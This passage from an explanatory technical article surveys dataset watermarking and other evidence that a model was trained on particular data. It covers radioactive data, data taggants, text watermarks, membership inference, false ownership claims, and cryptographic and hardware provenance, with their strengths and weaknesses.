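The owner could get around this problem with distillation, though nobody seems to have tried it for this purpose. The owner would send only ordinary photographs, which match nothing in the dataset, and train a student model on the answers. They could then run the improved white-box test with the marked images on their own computer, where the trainer cannot see them. In the extraction experiments, that combination detected 8 of 10 models.

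### Ordinary defences that erase the mark

A trainer can also remove the mark without knowing it exists. Szyller and Asokan examined how each of two common protections affects a model trained on radioactive data.

Adversarial training protects a model against people who alter images slightly to fool it. It replaces each training image with a version altered to cause a mistake, so the model learns to ignore small changes. Differentially private training protects the people whose data is in the training set by capping each example's influence and adding random noise to each update.

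Tekgul and Asokan marked 10% of the images in three ten-class datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and measured the loss gap.

| Dataset | Loss gap, no other protection | With differentially private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.284 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.191 | 0.11 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.202 | 0.19 | 0.003 |

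Adversarial training nearly eliminated the gap on all three datasets. Szyller and Asokan had set 0.01 as the lowest acceptable score, and every result was well below it. Adversarial training still protected the models, and accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 85% to 81%, a loss that many trainers would accept for a more robust model.

Adversarial training conflicts with the watermark because the owner makes the marks with the same kind of search that attackers use, and the training teaches the model to disregard what such searches produce. On CIFAR10, Szyller and Asokan trained against alterations of 10/255, the same limit that Sablayrolles and colleagues had set for changes to colour values in their ImageNet marks.

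Szyller and Asokan tried to preserve the mark by applying adversarial training only to the unmarked images and training on the marked ones separately, but the gap on CIFAR10 rose only from 0.003 to 0.004. The method would also require a trainer who knew which images were marked and wanted to preserve the mark. They argue that a larger model would not help either, because adversarial training stops the model from learning the mark.

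Differentially private training damaged the radioactive watermark less than Szyller and Asokan had expected. It did ruin a backdoor watermark made of 100 unusual images with wrong labels, which the CIFAR10 model then recognised 12% of the time instead of 97%. A model has to memorise such images one by one, and differentially private training prevents that by limiting each example's influence. Szyller and Asokan suggest that radioactive images survive better because many of them push the weights in the same few directions. Their survival is further evidence that the loss gap comes at least partly from the carriers, since a model trained this way can memorise very little about any one image.

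The CIFAR10 figure of 0.19 is less reassuring than it looks, though, because the privately trained model classified only 35% of images correctly, which is too inaccurate to sell. On MNIST, where the private model was 97% accurate, the gap fell by two thirds. The experiments also cover only black-box verification, so they don't show whether a white-box test would find a trace after adversarial training.

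Szyller and Asokan describe how the conflict could arise by accident. A company buys images from a supplier that marks its data, and the adversarial training it uses to protect its model from attacks removes the mark. They recommend that suppliers warn customers which training methods are incompatible with the data, but an owner whose images were taken without permission has no customer to warn. Because training can remove the mark, a negative test is poor evidence that a trainer did not use the data.

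Later work treats this as part of a general problem. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, look for rules that predict which protections interfere with each other. One rule is that two protections conflict if one relies on a weakness that the other repairs. Dataset watermarks rely on such a weakness, because they work only if small changes to training data can influence a model. Poisoning attacks exploit the same weakness, so defences against them also threaten watermarks. Asokan (2025), in *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, reports that the full set of rules was right for 90% of eight combinations from earlier studies and 81% of 30 new ones.

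### A more cautious verdict

According to the workshop paper's abstract, radioactive data can "effectively survive model extraction attacks". Knockoff nets is a limited test of that claim because it is designed to copy a model's behavior, not to remove a mark. Tekgul and Asokan planned to try removal methods such as fine-tuning, which retrains a model, and pruning, which cuts parts out of it. A backup slide from the conference reports that the mark persisted when they fine-tuned extracted models on unrelated data, but the other tests remained future work.

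Four months after the workshop, Atli Tekgül drew a narrower conclusion in *Securing Machine Learning* (2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper. According to its abstract, dataset watermarking and tracing methods can reliably demonstrate ownership only for big datasets with at least 30 classes, and only against adversaries with limited capabilities. The class threshold is rough, like the thresholds in the paper. The restriction on adversaries matters more, because an owner cannot choose who takes the data. Zhu, Liang and colleagues later found in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that a determined trainer could evade all eleven verification methods they tested, and concluded that earlier evaluations had created a false sense of security.

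## Does a positive test prove that the data was used?

Black-box verification detected the mark on every dataset, but Tekgul and Asokan concede that it has "no statistical guarantee". Any loss gap above zero counts as detection, even the 0.022 they measured on the small 10-class set. Their experiments cannot show how often an innocent company's model would have a gap that large. They wanted the test to come back negative for models trained on other datasets or on the unmarked originals, but every clean model they tried was trained on the originals. If the gaps of models trained on neither the originals nor the marked copies were split evenly around zero, the test would wrongly flag half of those models.

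### Why membership inference is weak proof

Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025) note in *Data Taggants* that querying a model in this way amounts to membership inference. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference cannot give convincing evidence against a commercial model, however much the techniques improve.

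To show that a result is evidence that the data was used, the owner has to know how often models trained without the data would produce the same result. Researchers can estimate this by training many such models. An owner who accuses a company cannot, because the owner does not know what else is in the training set or how the company trained the model, and retraining a large model would cost too much.

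The usual substitute is to run the test on material that the trainer cannot have used, such as articles published after the model was finished, and count the false positives. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to training. Even without that problem, the count can mislead. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other unseen article always gives a loss of 1. If a loss below 0.5 counted as proof, the test would give a false positive for half of the developers who didn't use that article, but it would show no false positives on the other articles.

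Some researchers compare items published just before and just after the model's cutoff date, which makes the two groups more alike. This works only for items from around that date, and the developer may have collected that kind of material much earlier.

Others compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This can mislead because drafts tend to be rougher and because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still predict the published text better than the Osborne version, because Wikipedia contains so much about Harry Potter.

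### Letting chance choose the mark

Zhang and colleagues show that the owner can avoid these problems by choosing the published version at random. Let X be a set of candidate versions. The owner draws one of them, x, with equal probability for each, and publishes it. Later the owner ranks all the candidates by the suspect model's loss, lowest first, and makes an accusation only if x is among the first k. If the draw was independent of the model's training, then

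P(false positive) ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. The proof takes one step. Whatever an innocent model is like, at most k candidates can occupy its first k places, and the random draw lands on one of them with probability at most k/|X|. The owner does not need to know the model's architecture, its other training data or how it would have behaved after different training.

For radioactive data, an owner could make 100 versions of the dataset from the same images, with new random carriers for each, then release one at random and keep the other 99 secret. The test is positive if a suspect model has a lower average loss on the released version than on any of the others, and its false-positive rate is at most 1%. This bound holds even if the trainer used the unmarked originals, because each version is then equally likely to have the lowest loss. The decoys suggested earlier for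 the improved white-box test rely on the same reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues count two kinds of random mark as sound evidence. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in the data, such as in a web page's code. The other is a watermark with a random key. The original white-box test for radioactive data is of the second kind, since its random carriers give the cosine a known distribution. The black-box test also uses random carriers, but it compares the marked images with clean ones instead of with other random marks, so the randomness does not strengthen its evidence.

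The chance that an accused company used the data depends on the test's false-positive rate, how likely the company was to use the data in the first place, and how many models the owner tested. A 1% false-positive rate therefore does not mean a 99% chance that the company used the data. At that rate, an owner who checks 200 unrelated models should expect up to two false alarms.

For a positive test to prove that the data was used, the randomly drawn mark must also have no other way to reach the model. A hidden random string is unlikely to spread, since nobody will quote it, but marked images could reach a company through someone else's collection without the company knowing where they came from. A company might also train its model on the answers of another model that carries the mark, and the extraction experiments showed that the mark can survive this. A positive test is therefore evidence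 that the mark reached the model, but it cannot show that the company took the dataset or lacked permission to use it.

### Data taggants

Bouaziz and colleagues designed a watermark for image datasets to give a guarantee of this kind, and the owner can check for it using only the model's answers. The owner first makes several secret keys, each an image of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label. Noise has no correct label, so a model that has not learned the keys can match their labels only by luck.

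The owner alters a small share of the dataset's ordinary images, leaving their labels correct, so that training on them also teaches a model the keys, which never appear in the dataset. Using a model of their own, the owner adjusts the pixels until a training step on the altered images would move the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the key itself.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the K keys and counts how many of the secret labels appear among its top k predictions. With C classes, an innocent model has a chance of k/C on each key. The p-value for h matches comes from the binomial distribution:

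p = Σ (K choose z) (k/C)^z (1 − k/C)^(K−z), summed over z from h to K

The experiments used ten keys, the top ten predictions and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With these settings, a model that was not trained on the data would match at least one key about 10% of the time and two or more about 0.4% of the time.

Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of the images and trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the resulting dataset. Over four runs, the models matched 87.5% of the keys on average, with a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Accuracy was 64.2%, the same as with clean data. Two backdoor watermarks, which also altered 0.1% of the images, failed in every run.

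The guarantee has a small gap, because Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten that a model could best learn from the altered images. If those tend to be keys that any model would match, their labels are no longer quite random. But the ten cannot contain more lucky matches than the original 20, so the chance of two or more such matches is at most 1.7%.

The test can still miss unauthorized training, even with a guarantee against false positives. The share of matched keys fell to between 15% and 33% when the trainer cropped and recoloured the images differently than the owner had planned for. Results were also less conclusive when the owner and the trainer used different families of network. The marks alter the images more than those of radioactive data do, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 28 decibels instead of 42, and some show faint patterns.

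In principle, the test suits datasets with few classes. If there are ten classes and only the model's first choice counts, five matches out of ten would give a p-value of about 0.002. But the ImageNet experiments can't show whether a small dataset has enough images to teach a model the keys.

### Watermarks in text

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, used the ranking idea to protect text. The owner has a language model paraphrase the documents before release. While the model writes, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, and the model slightly favours green words. A model trained on the paraphrases picks up some of this preference. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the watermarked documents and records how often the next word it predicts is green.

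Earlier studies used a standard formula to calculate p-values for such tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found signs that the formula can fail because the model, the documents and the key can interact. They instead score the real key alongside many random keys and calculate the p-value from its rank. If the real key ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on 131 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data included text from a collection of 1,500 documents about invented people and events, which the model could not have learned about elsewhere. When watermarked text made up about 6% of the tokens, the test separated trained from untrained models perfectly. At 0.05%, spread over several keys, it did little better than chance.

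Ordinary membership inference did at least as well on the same models, and was nearly perfect except at the lowest levels of exposure. But it relied on resources that an owner in a dispute would rarely have, such as comparison texts or other models known to have trained or not trained on the documents. The watermark test has the advantage of giving a valid p-value without these resources. It still needs the model's probabilities for every next token, which would be costly to collect from a commercial service, and the owner has to be willing to publish a paraphrase.

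One of the keys scored consistently high even on models that had not trained on it. This doesn't contradict the ranking lemma, which bounds the false-positive rate averaged over random draws of the key. But an owner who drew such a key could get false positives on many models. Positive results against several companies are therefore not independent evidence if they all depend on the same key.

### Dishonest owners

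These guarantees also assume that the owner chose at random. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues, including Asokan, examined what happens when an accuser cheats. They studied schemes for proving that someone has copied a model, in which the accuser presents test images that a copy should respond to in a telltale way.

A dishonest accuser can craft images that make almost any model for the same task give the telltale answers, including models that do not exist yet. Registering the images in advance with a trusted timestamp does not prevent this. With realistic thresholds, false claims succeeded against all six schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, and they also worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

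Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, none of which is a dataset watermark. The closest is dataset inference, which tests for signs that a model has learned from the owner's training set. Liu and colleagues defeated it by altering images so that any model would classify them more confidently. The same approach would probably work on the black-box test for radioactive data, since a "marked" image that is easier to classify also produces a positive loss gap.

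The white-box test has a different weakness. A dishonest owner could replace the random carrier for cats with the direction the marker model uses to recognise cats. Any competent classifier would align with that direction, so the p-value would be tiny.

Liu and colleagues consider several remedies. A judge could train independent models and reject any claim that also incriminates them, but this is expensive, and a resourceful accuser might find ways around it. The judge could generate the test images instead, but for many schemes would then have to deal with every model owner in advance, most of whom never go to court. Developers could protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of telltale answers from 94% to 33%, but it lowered accuracy by three points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. It would be a poor remedy for disputes over radioactive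 data, because it also removes the genuine mark.

In the May 2025 talk, Asokan summarised the drawbacks of these remedies as a bottleneck, expense and lost accuracy. Asokan also said that research had so far focused on dishonest suspects and that "robustness against false accusations needs improvement".

Dataset watermarks may be easier to fix, because a court only needs to be sure that the marks are random. The owner could register the images, the marker model and a secret number before release. A public lottery would then supply a second number, and a fixed formula would turn the two numbers into carriers. The owner could not choose the carriers, and the trainer could not work them out without the secret number. Ranking the released version against decoy versions would account for tricks in the images themselves, since those would help every version equally. Nobody seems to have tested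 such a procedure for radioactive data, and owners would have to register each dataset before knowing whether anyone would misuse it.

### Other evidence about training data

The owner must add a watermark before releasing the data, so it can't help trace copies that were released without one. In their survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) list radioactive data among the methods that alter a dataset slightly. They also describe methods that leave the dataset unchanged, but the ones that examine a suspect model rely on membership inference or similar signs in the model's behaviour.

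The main kinds of evidence make different demands:

| Evidence | What it needs | Whom a court has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark test | A mark added before release; access to the model's answers or weights | The owner, to have drawn the mark at random; in a black-box test, also the trainer, to answer honestly |
| Membership inference | The model's answers, usually with probabilities | The expert who estimates the false-positive rate |
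| Verbatim extraction | A generative model that reproduces long passages | Very few people, if others can repeat the query |
| Disclosure | A legal duty or a willing developer | The developer |
| Inspection of records | A court order or similar power, and surviving records | Whoever kept the records |
| Cryptographic proof | The trainer's cooperation from the start | The designers of the protocol |
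| Hardware attestation | Training on processors that can sign a record of their work | The maker of the processor |

Membership inference is also easy to evade. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) considered an accused developer who rewrites copyrighted texts before training. For each passage, a language model wrote three paraphrases, and a program chose the one that best kept the meaning while sharing few words with the original. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on the rewritten texts and tried nine membership inference methods. The methods performed much worse, although some signal remained in certain settings. Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests are insufficient on their own. They did not test watermarks, but paraphrasing would presumably weaken a watermark that depends on the choice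 of words.

Verbatim extraction is more persuasive. If a short prompt makes a model produce several sentences of an article word for word, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is close to zero for a long, unusual passage. Extraction works for data published without a mark, but only if the model has memorised the passage and can reproduce it. The owner of an image dataset cannot use this method against an image classifier, because a classifier outputs labels rather than images.

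Courts may not need these tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that training on books did not infringe copyright. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. They expect technical evidence to matter more when a developer admits nothing.

Disclosure rules could prevent some of these disputes. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary can describe broad sources without listing every work, so it may not show whether a developer used a particular dataset. The rule also doesn't cover a company that trains an ordinary image classifier.

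Inspecting the training files would answer the question more directly, if the trainer kept them and hands over all of them. A watermark too weak to decide the case could still be useful, because a positive result with a known false-positive rate would give a judge a reason to order the inspection.

Cryptography could in theory replace trust in the trainer's records. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, describes a protocol for a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. Before training, the bank and the company each publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes their data without revealing it. Afterwards, the company supplies a proof that every training step used the committed data correctly. An auditor checks the proof and compares each training record with the bank's set,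 without seeing the contents of either.

The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. With 23 features per record and 256 records per step, the company needed about 3 seconds and 80 kilobytes to prove each step, so a thousand steps would take 50 minutes and 80 megabytes. The protocol also seals the training data in two different forms and assumes without proof that both contain the same records. Sharma calls closing that gap the highest priority.

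Hardware attestation would avoid most of this computation by having the processor sign a record of the program and data it used. But like the cryptographic protocol, it has to be in place before training begins. A trainer who plans to use a dataset without permission has no reason to set up either unless customers or the law require it.
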